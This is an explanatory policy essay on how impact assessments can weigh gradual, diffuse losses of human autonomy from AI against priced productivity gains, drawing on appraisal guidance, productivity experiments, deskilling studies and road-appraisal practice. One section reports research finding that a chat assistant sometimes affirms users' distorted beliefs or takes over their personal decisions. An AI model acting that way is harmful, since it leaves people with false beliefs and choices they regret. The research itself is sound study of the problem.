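# How Regulators Can Weigh Diffuse Losses of Autonomy Against Measurable AI Productivity Gains

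## What regulators compare, and what counts as a loss of autonomy

Before a government adopts a rule, its officials usually write an impact assessment, which sets out the costs and benefits they expect. Their main tool is cost-benefit analysis, which measures a policy's gains and losses against what would happen without it, in money as far as possible. Governments now apply this method to rules on artificial intelligence (AI), where productivity and autonomy are both at stake. Productivity, the output people produce per hour of work, is easy to convert into money because labour and most products have market prices. Autonomy, a person's effective ability to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them, has no market price, and AI can reduce it in steps so small that nobody notices a change from one month to the next.

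Suppose a rule gives 10 million workers the right to have a human reconsider decisions that AI systems make about their shifts and tasks. Employers must pay staff to hear the requests, and they lose some output because they can no longer schedule work as tightly. In this illustration, the staff costs and lost output come to £400 million a year, or £40 per worker. These are round numbers, not official estimates. The rule is meant to leave workers some control over their working lives, which is much harder to quantify than the cost.

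### From baseline to net benefit

The analyst begins with the baseline, the situation they expect without the rule. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's appraisal manual, calls this "business as usual". For the example rule, this means that AI systems go on assigning shifts and employers keep whatever appeal procedures they already have. If a third of the workers can already take a complaint to a manager with the power to change the rota, the analyst should credit the rule with little benefit for them. The baseline is also a forecast, so if AI scheduling would spread over the next decade anyway, the baseline should include that spread.

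Regulators next list the effects, sorted by who bears them. The UK government asks officials to include effects on other public bodies, households, businesses and charities, as well as on the body proposing the rule. A fine that a firm pays to the state cancels out of the total, because the state gains what the firm loses. The afternoon a manager spends reviewing rotas does count as a cost, because the manager could have used that time for something else.

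The analyst then tries to quantify each effect, which means counting it in any unit, and to monetise it, which means converting the count into money. British officials should monetise effects where they can, quantify those they cannot monetise, and describe in words those they lack the evidence to count. Effects on wages and greenhouse gas emissions can generally be monetised, while effects on national security generally cannot. The UK government does not require officials to monetise everything and wants them to concentrate on the effects most likely to decide between the options. For the example rule, the analyst can estimate the cost of requests for reconsideration by multiplying the hours they take by managers' hourly wages. The number of requests also gives some information about the effect on workers, but no wage rate can convert it into the value of having a say.

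Money in different years is not directly comparable, since people generally prefer to have benefits sooner and to pay costs later. Discounting deals with this by shrinking future amounts. The present value of what happens in year *t* is

PV = (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

where Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs the analyst expects in that year, after removing general inflation, and r is the discount rate. At a rate of 3%, £1,000 in ten years' time counts as £744 today, and £1,000 in thirty years' time as £412. The last step adds up the present values for all the years. The sum is the net benefit, which British officials call net present social value. For regulations they normally look ten years ahead. If the example rule costs £400 million in each of those ten years, the total is £4 billion before discounting and about £3.41 billion after it.

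The choice of discount rate is partly a judgement about how much the future should count. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the British finance ministry, Freeman and Groom (2026) break down the 3.5% rate that the UK had used for two decades. Half a percentage point was for impatience, two points were for economic growth, on the reasoning that an extra pound matters less to people who will be richer, and one point was for the risk of catastrophe. They recommended 3% instead, with 2% as the risk-free rate and 1% for the risk that a project's benefits rise and fall with the economy. The change makes little difference to the example rule, which would cost £3.33 billion at the old rate.

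Freeman and Groom also recommend that the discount rate reflect only timing and risk, and this matters more for autonomy. If something will become scarcer and so more valuable, as ecosystems may, they want the analyst to show its rising value in the benefits, on the top line of the formula. By the same reasoning, a regulator who expects control over one's own decisions to become scarcer as AI spreads would show that control as rising in value. But the regulator would need a starting figure for that value, and lowering the discount rate does nothing for an effect without one.

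What happens, then, to the effects that stay in words? Officials describe them beside the total, in a summary table that goes to the minister or other decision maker. A simplified one for the example rule might look like this:

| Effect | Form | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs and forgone productivity | Money | £400 million a year; £3.41 billion in present value |
| Decisions that a human reconsiders | Number | A yearly count, with no price |
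| Workers' control over shifts and tasks | Words | A short description |

The example leaves out any benefits that an analyst could price, such as lower staff turnover, so the rule loses £3.41 billion on the money row and the case for it depends entirely on the other two rows. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025: One year on* (2026), no single summary figure is enough to judge value for money, and a proposal whose priced benefits fall short of its costs may still pass if its unpriced benefits are significant. The Treasury adds that such proposals should face rigorous scrutiny.

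When the main benefits have no price, officials can fall back on cost-effectiveness analysis, which puts only the costs into money and compares options by what each delivers for its cost. This can show whether a central review office would handle the workers' requests more cheaply than each employer would, but not whether the right to reconsideration is worth £400 million a year.

### Which guidance applies

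In the United States, Executive Order 12866 of 1993 requires federal agencies to analyse costs and benefits, and Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, sets out the detailed method. The 2003 version of the circular is in force. A revision of November 2023 applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, but the Office rescinded it in February 2025, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts. Some web pages still present the 2023 text as current.

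The UK's current edition, dated February 2026, covers regulations as well as public spending and still gives a discount rate of 3.5%. The University of York (2026) reported in November that the finance minister had confirmed the cut to 3% in the autumn Budget. The government will now review the rate every five years. The date from which every assessment must use the new rate is less clear, because York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* still described the cut that same month as something the Treasury "will" do. Assessments from late 2026 may well use either rate, so readers comparing two of them should check which rate each uses.

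The European Union's equivalent is the European Commission's Better Regulation Guidelines. They set the requirements for impact assessments, consultation, scrutiny and later evaluation, according to *Speed Over Substance* (2026), a paper from the think tank EPICENTER. On 28 April 2026 the Commission presented a reform package to reduce red tape and speed up law-making. The package's measures will be added to the guidelines gradually, according to a text from the Council of the EU. In September this overhaul was still planned, so the existing guidelines remain the reference for now.

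Critics of the plan worry that the Commission will skip assessments when it considers a proposal urgent. The Commission has replied that it will carry out more assessments than before, with exceptions "strictly limited and properly documented". The Good Lobby, a campaign group, answers in *The Commission's response to our demand* (2026) that the definition of urgency is broad enough to excuse almost any omission. It also objects to a simplified cost model for amendments by the European Parliament and the Council. This procedural dispute bears on autonomy because firms can usually estimate compliance costs at short notice, while evidence on people's control over their decisions takes far longer to gather. A shortened procedure is therefore likely to go ahead without that evidence.

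### What a person can lose

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy as a capacity for self-rule and divides it into authenticity, agency and competence. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own and do not come from manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Competence covers understanding, planning and self-regulation. The other two depend on competence because people need it to form their own judgements and act on them.

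AI can affect each of them in ordinary ways. Someone who has a chatbot write every difficult letter may lose competence, and find after a year or two that they can no longer write a complaint to their landlord unaided. Authenticity is at stake when a person asks for help with a comment on a local planning dispute, the software's suggestions all favor one side, and the person comes away with an opinion they never examined. The worry is about influence that people would reject if they saw how it worked, not persuasion by argument, which leaves their autonomy intact.

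People can lose agency while their skills and opinions stay intact. If a scheduling program sets a shop assistant's rota, she may know why she cannot work on Saturday but have nobody to tell. The example rule is aimed at this kind of loss. It would not help the letter writer, and it might help the shop assistant less than intended if she cannot follow how the program made its decision and so cannot say what is wrong with it. An assessment that records only "effects on autonomy" would hide these differences and mix up the evidence, since a skills test, an opinion survey and a count of the decisions left to workers measure different things.

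### Diffuse, gradual and hard to price

People often call the loss of autonomy to AI "diffuse" and mean several things at once. Strictly, a diffuse harm is small for each person but spread over very many people. It need not be slow or hard to value. If a phone company overcharges 10 million customers by £2 each on a single bill, the harm is sudden and totals £20 million. An effect may be too small for a survey to detect in any one person, or seem too small to list. If the analyst therefore records it as zero per person, the total will also be zero, however many people are affected.

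A harm can also be gradual, building up over time through steps that each look unimportant. Noise damages a factory worker's hearing in this way. The victim may be one person, and insurers have long paid for such injuries, but no particular shift caused the deafness. An assessment can miss a gradual harm because most of the damage may fall outside the ten years it covers, or because the baseline may already include the earlier steps, so that each new one looks like a minor change from normal. Evidence also comes late. Bengio and colleagues point out that few studies have followed users over long periods, and that policymakers struggle to tell a short-term adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change in how people decide.

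Some harms are hard to price even though they are sudden and affect few people. An official who refuses a family the burial rites of their religion does them a serious wrong. The analyst knows who was harmed and when, but has no rate for converting that wrong into pounds. Losses of autonomy can be hard even to count, before anyone tries to price them. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI, and that it is also hard to measure in practice.

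The slow decline of a common skill across a whole population is diffuse, gradual and hard to price. When an AI system dismisses one worker without appeal, the loss is concentrated and immediate, but still hard to price. Each of these properties needs its own remedy. Adding up losses across people helps account for a diffuse loss, and adding them up across years helps account for a gradual one, but neither produces a price. Even an ideal price for autonomy doesn't help if the analyst has recorded the effect as zero.

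Autonomy can also count against regulation. AI tools can make difficult subjects in medicine and public health easier to understand, and a person who hands routine work to a machine may have more attention left for choices they care about. Bengio and colleagues observe that people often delegate to AI because it is convenient, so a measure that makes them work without it would take away benefits they want. Even the example rule could restrict some of the workers it protects. Suppose an employer responds to it by sending every rota change through a human supervisor. A nurse who used to get the software's instant approval for a shift swap at midnight now waits until Monday for an answer. She loses some autonomy under a rule meant mainly to protect it, and an honest assessment would list both effects.

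## What has been measured: productivity gains and effects on autonomy

The evidence only partly justifies trusting the example rule's £400 million more than anything in the row about workers' control, as an official assessing the rule probably will. Researchers have run careful experiments on both productivity and the loss of skill, mostly with a few dozen to a thousand people over hours or months. Both kinds of result become less reliable when extrapolated to a whole economy. The productivity figures look firmer largely because economists have a standard way to extrapolate them, while nobody has one for autonomy.

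### From a saved hour to a national figure

A productivity estimate usually starts with the time a task takes. Researchers give some people an AI tool, keep it from others and compare how long they need for similar work. Economists then scale the saving up. In its simplest form the calculation is

G = s × e × a

where G is the national gain, s is the average saving on a task, e is the share of all work that AI could help with (exposure), and a is the share of that work for which people actually use it (adoption). Suppose AI cuts the cost of a task by 30%, 40% of work is exposed, and businesses use AI for a quarter of that work within ten years. The gain is 3%, or about 0.3% a year. An economist who puts exposure at 20% gets half as much from the same experiment.

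*Miracle or Myth?*, by the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief, uses a fuller version of this method. Any such version also needs an assumption about how industries affect one another. If AI makes software cheap but does little for nursing, people spend a larger share of their money on nursing, so nursing, which has barely improved, counts for more in the total.

In a European Central Bank (ECB) survey, the median AI user saved three hours a week, about 7.7% of working time, as the Cyprus Mail reported in *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). But only 48.8% of workers both used AI and saved time with it, which implies a saving of roughly 3.8% of all working hours (48.8% of 7.7%). The estimate is rough because a small group reported very large savings, and the median does not reflect their size. The ECB's researchers were more concerned about what happens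 to the saved hours. An hour saved adds to productivity only if the worker produces something in it and the employer has a use for the result.

The workers also estimated these savings themselves, and people don't always notice the time they spend checking and correcting what AI produces. *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that 56% of AI users in another ECB survey said they completed more work. Those who saw no increase most often blamed the time spent on this checking and correcting.

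### Experiments with programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. A random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The margin of error was wide, from 2% to 39% longer.

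That trial tested the AI tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR, the research organisation that ran it, began a second round with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten returning developers and 4% less for the newcomers, though both margins of error included no effect. METR considers the results unreliable because the people who expected most from AI had begun to avoid the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of the developers also said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR concludes that the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured.

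These refusals are also a small piece of evidence about autonomy, but they are hard to interpret. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The developer may be feeling a loss of competence, or may equally have a sensible preference for a better tool.

A later METR pilot avoided the problem by giving every participant AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a program run faster, some with Anthropic's model Fable 5 and others with the older Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because this figure compares two models, a regulator cannot use it to work out what an employer would lose by doing without AI. A baseline requires comparing work with and without AI, which becomes harder as good tools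 spread.

### What reaches the firm

Faster workers do not always make a firm more productive. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or never. After firms brought in coding agents, which carry out long programming tasks with little supervision, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code. But the firms did not complete significantly more pieces of software, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%. The extra code was delayed in review, where colleagues took longer to check it, commented on it more and asked for more revisions.

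Surveys of managers give a similar impression. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia about AI's effects on their firms. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. They expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three. Another survey, of euro area firms, found no significant overall difference in productivity between users and non-users, though technology firms that had adopted AI were more likely to report gains (Cyprus Mail, *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress*, 2026). However, Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, has presented evidence of a 4% rise in labour productivity among EU firms that adopted AI, according to the technology news site NeuronFeed (2026).

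An impact assessment can therefore overstate a rule's cost if it treats all the time saved as output. Suppose the example rule's £400 million cost includes £250 million of lost output, which the analyst calculated from the time managers save when software writes the rota. If only 40% of those savings would have become output, which is about the highest share consistent with Chen and Stratton's figures for code, the lost output falls to £100 million and the rule's total cost to £250 million. The right percentage for scheduling could be higher or lower, but the analyst has to choose one, and using 100% by default is also an assumption.

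### National estimates and their spread

Economists usually express the national gain as extra growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that additional labour and capital cannot explain. In July 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, put the median estimate at about 0.5 percentage points a year and stressed how uncertain it was. A BIS text on emerging market economies cites an estimate of 0.07 points a year from the economist Daron Acemoglu and estimates of 0.3 to 0.9 points from three other groups, which were higher partly because those groups assumed more exposure to AI. After ten years, the lowest of these figures would leave an economy 0.7% more productive and the highest 9.4%.

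Estimates from the same research team can also differ considerably. The 2024 version of *Miracle or Myth?* estimated a range of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of total factor productivity growth a year, while the version for an American economics conference estimated 0.3 to 0.9.

Comparing these figures requires checking what each one measures. The OECD working paper *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* estimates labour productivity gains of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year for countries such as the United States and the UK, where finance and information technology are large. Gains in some other G7 countries are up to 50% smaller. Labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, so estimates of it tend to be higher than those for TFP. Lane's own forecast of more than four points, in Reuters' *AI may boost euro area productivity growth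 by 4% in 10 years* (2026), appears to be a total for the decade. If so, it comes to a little over 0.4 points a year, although the total sounds several times larger than the BIS median.

Sources disagree about whether official statistics already show an AI effect. A talk abstract published by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, attributes half of the growth in US business labour productivity between 2017 and 2024 to software and software research, but that includes all software, much of it unrelated to AI. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* calls the evidence for large gains thin. In 2025 US output grew about two percentage points faster than employment, but the same has happened in nearly a third of the years since 1950, so it is not by itself a sign of a productivity boom.

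### Conversations that could weaken a person's judgement

The largest body of data on AI's effects on autonomy so far comes from the records of an AI company, Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with the company's assistant, Claude, during one week of December 2025.

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what someone values, they mainly measured "disempowerment potential", a conversation's potential to lead to one of these outcomes. It takes three forms. In reality distortion, the assistant may leave the user with false beliefs, for instance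 by agreeing that the government is plotting against them. In value judgement distortion, the user leaves moral questions to the assistant, such as whether a partner is a bad person. In action distortion, the user has the assistant make or carry out personal decisions, including the exact wording of a message to an ex-partner.

An AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues checked a sample of the ratings against human judgements, and more than 95% were within one level of the human rating. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, because it counts a "severe" rating as a match even when the human rating was "moderate".

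Severe cases were rare. The most common form, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two forms each had a rate between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% on health, but less than 1% on software development. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion.

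Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs that harm had actually occurred, beyond the potential for it. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. In 0.018%, the user appeared to disown something they had done, often sending an AI-drafted message they then regretted. The researchers found no such cases involving value judgements. They think these rates are probably too low, because a person who regrets something a month later has little reason to tell the chatbot.

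To study the trend, Sharma and colleagues needed older data, which they had only for conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. In a sample of more than 500,000 of these, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics cannot explain all of the increase, since the rate also rose within those topics. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in the software, and the researchers do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

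The most awkward finding for a regulator is that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to reduce their autonomy. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief were also more satisfied than average, while those who had acted against their own values were much less satisfied. A regulator who relied on user satisfaction would count many of these conversations as benefits, and perhaps some of them are. One possibility raised in the paper is that people simply want to defer to someone, and deferring is not in itself a loss of autonomy.

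Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately and did not follow any person from one to the next, so they could not detect gradual harm. They also counted only conversations that might weaken a user's judgement. A net figure would require counting those that strengthened it as well.

### Skills that fade or never form

Under this definition, losing a skill does not always disempower someone. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where he wants if he has satellite navigation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which counts competence as part of autonomy, cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage "automation bias", the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. Unlike the sailor, a person who can no longer tell when an AI system is wrong has lost an ability that the tool does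 not replace.

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that detects possible growths during the examination, and then used it on some dates but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those in the three months after (recounted in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations.

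Zhou, a gastroenterologist, points out that the study's two groups of patients differed in sex and sedation, that other differences may remain after adjustment, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in its search.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the drop in detection reported among Polish doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 29.7% of examinations in the first phase and 30.0% in the last. The margin of error includes a drop of about four percentage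 points, so a modest loss is possible. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Detection may decline while doctors alternate between working with and without AI, then recover once they stop using it, but neither study tested this.

Patients may still benefit overall. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. If so, the doctor's lost skill would matter mainly when the system is down or someone has to overrule it. Losing this skill is also very different from losing self-rule, since a doctor who misses more polyps is as free as before to run her own life.

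One concern is that learners who use AI may never develop the skill themselves. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster on average. Among the 52 participants, those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz about the concepts they had just used, and those without averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the non-AI group's score, though news reports often describe it as "17% lower". Anthropic, which published the trial, sells coding assistants, so it had little commercial reason to want this result.

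Developers' scores seem to have depended heavily on how they used the AI. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40% (InfoQ, 2026). But the developers chose how to use it, so those who asked questions may already have been more curious or capable.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment with 55 student programmers in which AI saved time but reduced recall. Students with AI finished one task in an average of 5.9 minutes, compared with 11.4 minutes for those without it. Straight after the session, 48% of the students with AI could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 85% of those without it. A firm's productivity figures would include the time saved but not the loss of recall.

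People may also give up sooner after using AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 168 people answered reading comprehension questions. About half had AI help on all but the last three questions. On those three, this group answered 76% correctly, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped more questions.

Most of these effects appeared within a single day. The longest follow-up among the learning experiments discussed in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) was 45 days, after which people who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the other participants. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period, with data on 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, but without random assignment. Signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower skill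 growth among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. Strong programmers may use AI in a way that helps them learn, or they may have improved anyway.

### Evidence of greater control

Some experiments point the other way. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students learned a subject with or without AI, then took a test on which AI was forbidden. The learning session raised scores considerably in both groups, and the gain was about a quarter larger with AI. Part of that advantage remained a week later. Some students broke the rules, more often in the AI group, but excluding all the rule-breakers only reduced the advantage and did not eliminate it.

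The effect of an AI tool on learning can depend on its design. Fan describes a trial in which Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 high-school students either an ordinary chatbot or one that offered hints instead of solutions. Compared with the control group, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Students who got hints did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam. In another trial, 968 people improved markedly at responding with empathy after practising with AI feedback.

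AI can also widen what people are able to do, whether or not they learn from it. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE, 2026) cites OECD evidence that AI can reduce physical strain at work and help include people with disabilities. It also warns of excessive algorithmic management and opaque decisions. A worker could gain agency from an AI tool that lets them do a job for the first time, then lose some of it to another that sets their hours.

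Fan concludes that no existing result supports a claim about the whole population in either direction, because the experiments are small and the huge records of AI use do not show what people can do without it. Productivity researchers face much the same gap and fill it by assuming figures for exposure and adoption. One could do the same for skill by multiplying the 17 points in Shen and Tamkin's trial by the share of workers who are learning something and the share who leave the work to AI. The result would mean little, because different skills have no common unit. Economists can use prices to add software and haircuts together, but they have no similar way to add scores on a programming quiz to polyp detection.

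### What officials can already count

Officials can still count autonomy losses without putting a price on them, as long as they don't combine different units. Most of the units below come from the experiments and records above, but the last would have to come from employers.

| Unit | Result so far | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with severe disempowerment potential, per 10,000 | 7.6 for reality distortion (Sharma and colleagues) | Whether anyone was worse off |
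| Conversations with signs of actual harm, per 10,000 | 4.8 for beliefs, 1.8 for actions (Sharma and colleagues) | People who never notice, or never mention it |
| Score on a test without AI | 17 points lower (Shen and Tamkin) | Whether the person needs the skill |
| Professionals' success rate without AI | 6 points lower in Poland (Zhou); no significant change in Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | Results when the AI is on |
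| Share of problems solved after AI is withdrawn | 76% against 89% (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*) | How long the effect lasts |
| Share of people who hold back tasks they would have to do without AI | 30% to 50% of developers (METR) | Whether they cannot or would rather not |
| Automated decisions that a person can get a human to change | No figure yet | The value of knowing that one could ask |

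The last row is the relevant one for the example rule, which concerns agency rather than skill or belief. Suppose 2% of the 10 million workers ask for reconsideration once a year and managers change one decision in four. That makes 200,000 requests and 50,000 changed decisions a year, which an employer can log at little cost. The log would miss a worker who never asks but takes a Thursday evening class because she knows she could get a clashing shift changed. To include her, officials would have to survey workers before and after the rule takes effect, asking whether they know whom to turn to and whether they think that person could change a decision.

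## How small, gradual losses disappear, and how cumulative assessment can count them

Suppose officials run that survey every year, and everyone, including employers, accepts its finding that each new AI system leaves workers with slightly less discretion. Every impact assessment the government publishes could still omit this loss without anyone trying to hide it, because several common appraisal practices, most of them sensible, can leave it out.

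### How the loss drops out

Analysts have limited time, so they set aside effects below some level of significance. Imagine a warehouse that installs 20 AI tools over the years, one to time the breaks, another to choose the picking routes, and so on. Each tool comes under a separate rule or approval, and each removes 0.5% of the discretion a worker still has over how she does her job. If officials treat anything under 1% as insignificant, they set aside all 20 losses. After n tools, her remaining discretion is

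Dₙ = D₀ × (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

where D₀ is the discretion she started with. After 20 tools she has 90.5% of it. She has lost about 9.5%, more than nine times the level at which a single loss would have counted.

This arithmetic assumes that the tools do not interact. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that harms from AI often arise from combinations of parts that are harmless alone. Paz offers no data, but this could happen if one tool fixes workers' shifts and another stops colleagues from swapping them. A worker would still have a way to get Saturday off under either tool alone, but not under both. The true loss could therefore be larger than 9.5%. It could also be smaller if two tools take over the same decision, since she can lose that decision only once.

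Each assessment usually takes the situation left by earlier losses as its baseline, so every loss looks small however long the process goes on. The twentieth tool removes 0.5% of the discretion that the first nineteen left. After 139 tools, the worker would have lost more than half of her original discretion, but no assessment would have shown a loss greater than 0.5%.

| Tools installed | Loss in the latest assessment | Loss since the first tool |
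|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% |

Many assessments of regulations also stop after ten years. If the warehouse adds one tool a year for twenty years, and the analyst sums each year's shortfall from the original level, only about 27% of the total falls within the first ten. Transport officials look much further ahead. Bath and North East Somerset Council's *Appendix J Main Economic Assumptions* gives an appraisal period of 60 years for a scheme costing about £9 million. Some critics of this practice consider effects so far ahead too uncertain for the standard discount rate and want a much higher one, according to *Savings in travel time* (2010), an article from the economics consultancy Oxera.

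A longer window includes later losses, but discounting shrinks them. A loss in year 15 keeps about 64% of its value at the UK's new rate of 3%, 60% at 3.5% (1 ÷ 1.035¹⁵), and 36% at 7%, one of the rates in the 2003 American guidance. A productivity gain in year 15 shrinks by the same proportion, so the method itself isn't biased. But software can save time in the year a firm installs it, while a skill may take a decade to fade, so discounting tends to reduce the loss more than the gain.

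By year 15, the people affected may no longer report a loss. A worker who used to choose her own route may resent the software in its first year and hardly think about it in the fifth. A colleague who joins in the sixth year has nothing to compare it with. Officials who measure the loss by asking people how satisfied they are may find very little. Oxera describes a similar puzzle in happiness research, where people's answers show no upward trend despite rising incomes and better health, perhaps because people judge their lives against what they expect.

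The worker who has adapted to losing a choice may be right not to miss it. People do stop wanting things that were never worth much to them, and an official who overrules her present wishes in favor of her former ones is hardly defending her autonomy. But officials cannot tell from her contentment whether she decided that the choice did not matter or forgot that she once had it. For that, they need a record of what she could decide before and after the change, as well as of how she feels.

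### Small decisions and imperceptible harms

The economist Alfred Kahn described the general problem in his 1966 article "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), Kahn imagines a hundred consumers whose small choices add up to a large change in the market, which they might have voted against if asked. His best-known example is the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. It closed because travellers preferred cars, buses and planes in good weather, although the train was the only reliable way out of town in bad weather.

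Kahn also observed that a business usually sees more of the total than its customers do, because each of its decisions anticipates many purchases. Similarly, a firm that sells scheduling software to a thousand employers sees more of the total than the workers do, or than an official who assesses one tool at a time. Kahn's argument shows that the hundred consumers' separate choices are poor evidence of what they think of the total. It does not show that the total is bad, since they might have voted for the change.

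In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit challenged the view that a loss too small to notice is no loss at all. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that raises the pain of a thousand victims by an amount nobody can feel. By the end, all the victims are in severe pain. Parfit held that each torturer acts wrongly, because each act belongs to a set that together causes terrible harm. His argument is about responsibility and starts from a total that everyone agrees is terrible, so a regulator who relies on it still has to show that 20 small losses of discretion add up to something that matters.

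### The seconds that officials do count

Officials routinely add up very small effects when they appraise roads. The British Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* (2025) asks analysts to report separately time savings of up to two minutes, two to five minutes, and more than five minutes, but it finds no evidence for valuing a minute differently in each group. A thousand drivers who save one minute each therefore count for as much as a hundred similar drivers who save ten. Analysts also value lost time the same way as saved time, and subtract small delays from small savings.

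These small savings can make up most of a road's benefit to ordinary travellers. Highways England's March 2020 *Appraisal Summary Table* for widening the A1 between Alnwick and Ellingham values faster journeys for commuters and other private travellers at £16.3 million, of which about £15.6 million comes from savings of less than two minutes. Nobody seems to know how typical that is. When a member of the House of Lords asked what share of road benefits came from savings of two minutes or less, ministers replied that it varies between projects and that they hold no central figure, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport*.

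Critics have long argued that drivers do not notice a saving of one minute, or lose it again at the next junction. Survey evidence partly supports them. Researchers at the University of Leeds analysed survey answers from 1999 about choices between quicker and cheaper journeys. Savings of more than about ten minutes had a fairly steady value per minute. Shorter savings were worth less per minute, and those under five minutes almost nothing.

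Chris Riley, who wrote the Oxera article, gives two reasons for not taking these answers at face value. If a ten-minute saving is worth an average of 5p a minute but the first five minutes are worth nothing, each of the next five must be worth 10p, more than any minute before or after them, which is hard to believe. Riley also points out that several small schemes, each saving under five minutes, would appear to have little or no benefit, while one large scheme with the same total saving would have a substantial one. The Leeds researchers suggested that people undervalue small savings in surveys because they don't notice them, or because their schedules leave them no immediate use for the time. Riley accepts this but raises the awkward question of why officials should overrule travellers who think a small saving is worthless.

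Partly for consistency, the government values time savings of different lengths at a single rate, based on what people would pay to save ten minutes. The Department for Transport's *Understanding and valuing the impacts of transport investment* says that appraisals must "add up", so the values of two separate improvements must sum to the value of making both at once. *Updating the Value of Travel Time* (Dekker, Batley and colleagues, 2025), a study for the same department, calls the choice of reference length arbitrary and shows that it changes the values considerably. *The value of small time savings for non-business travel* (Daly, Tsang and Rohr, 2014) reviews the policies of eleven governments and makes a case for going back to evidence of what travellers actually do, because hypothetical choices are a poor guide to the value of small savings.

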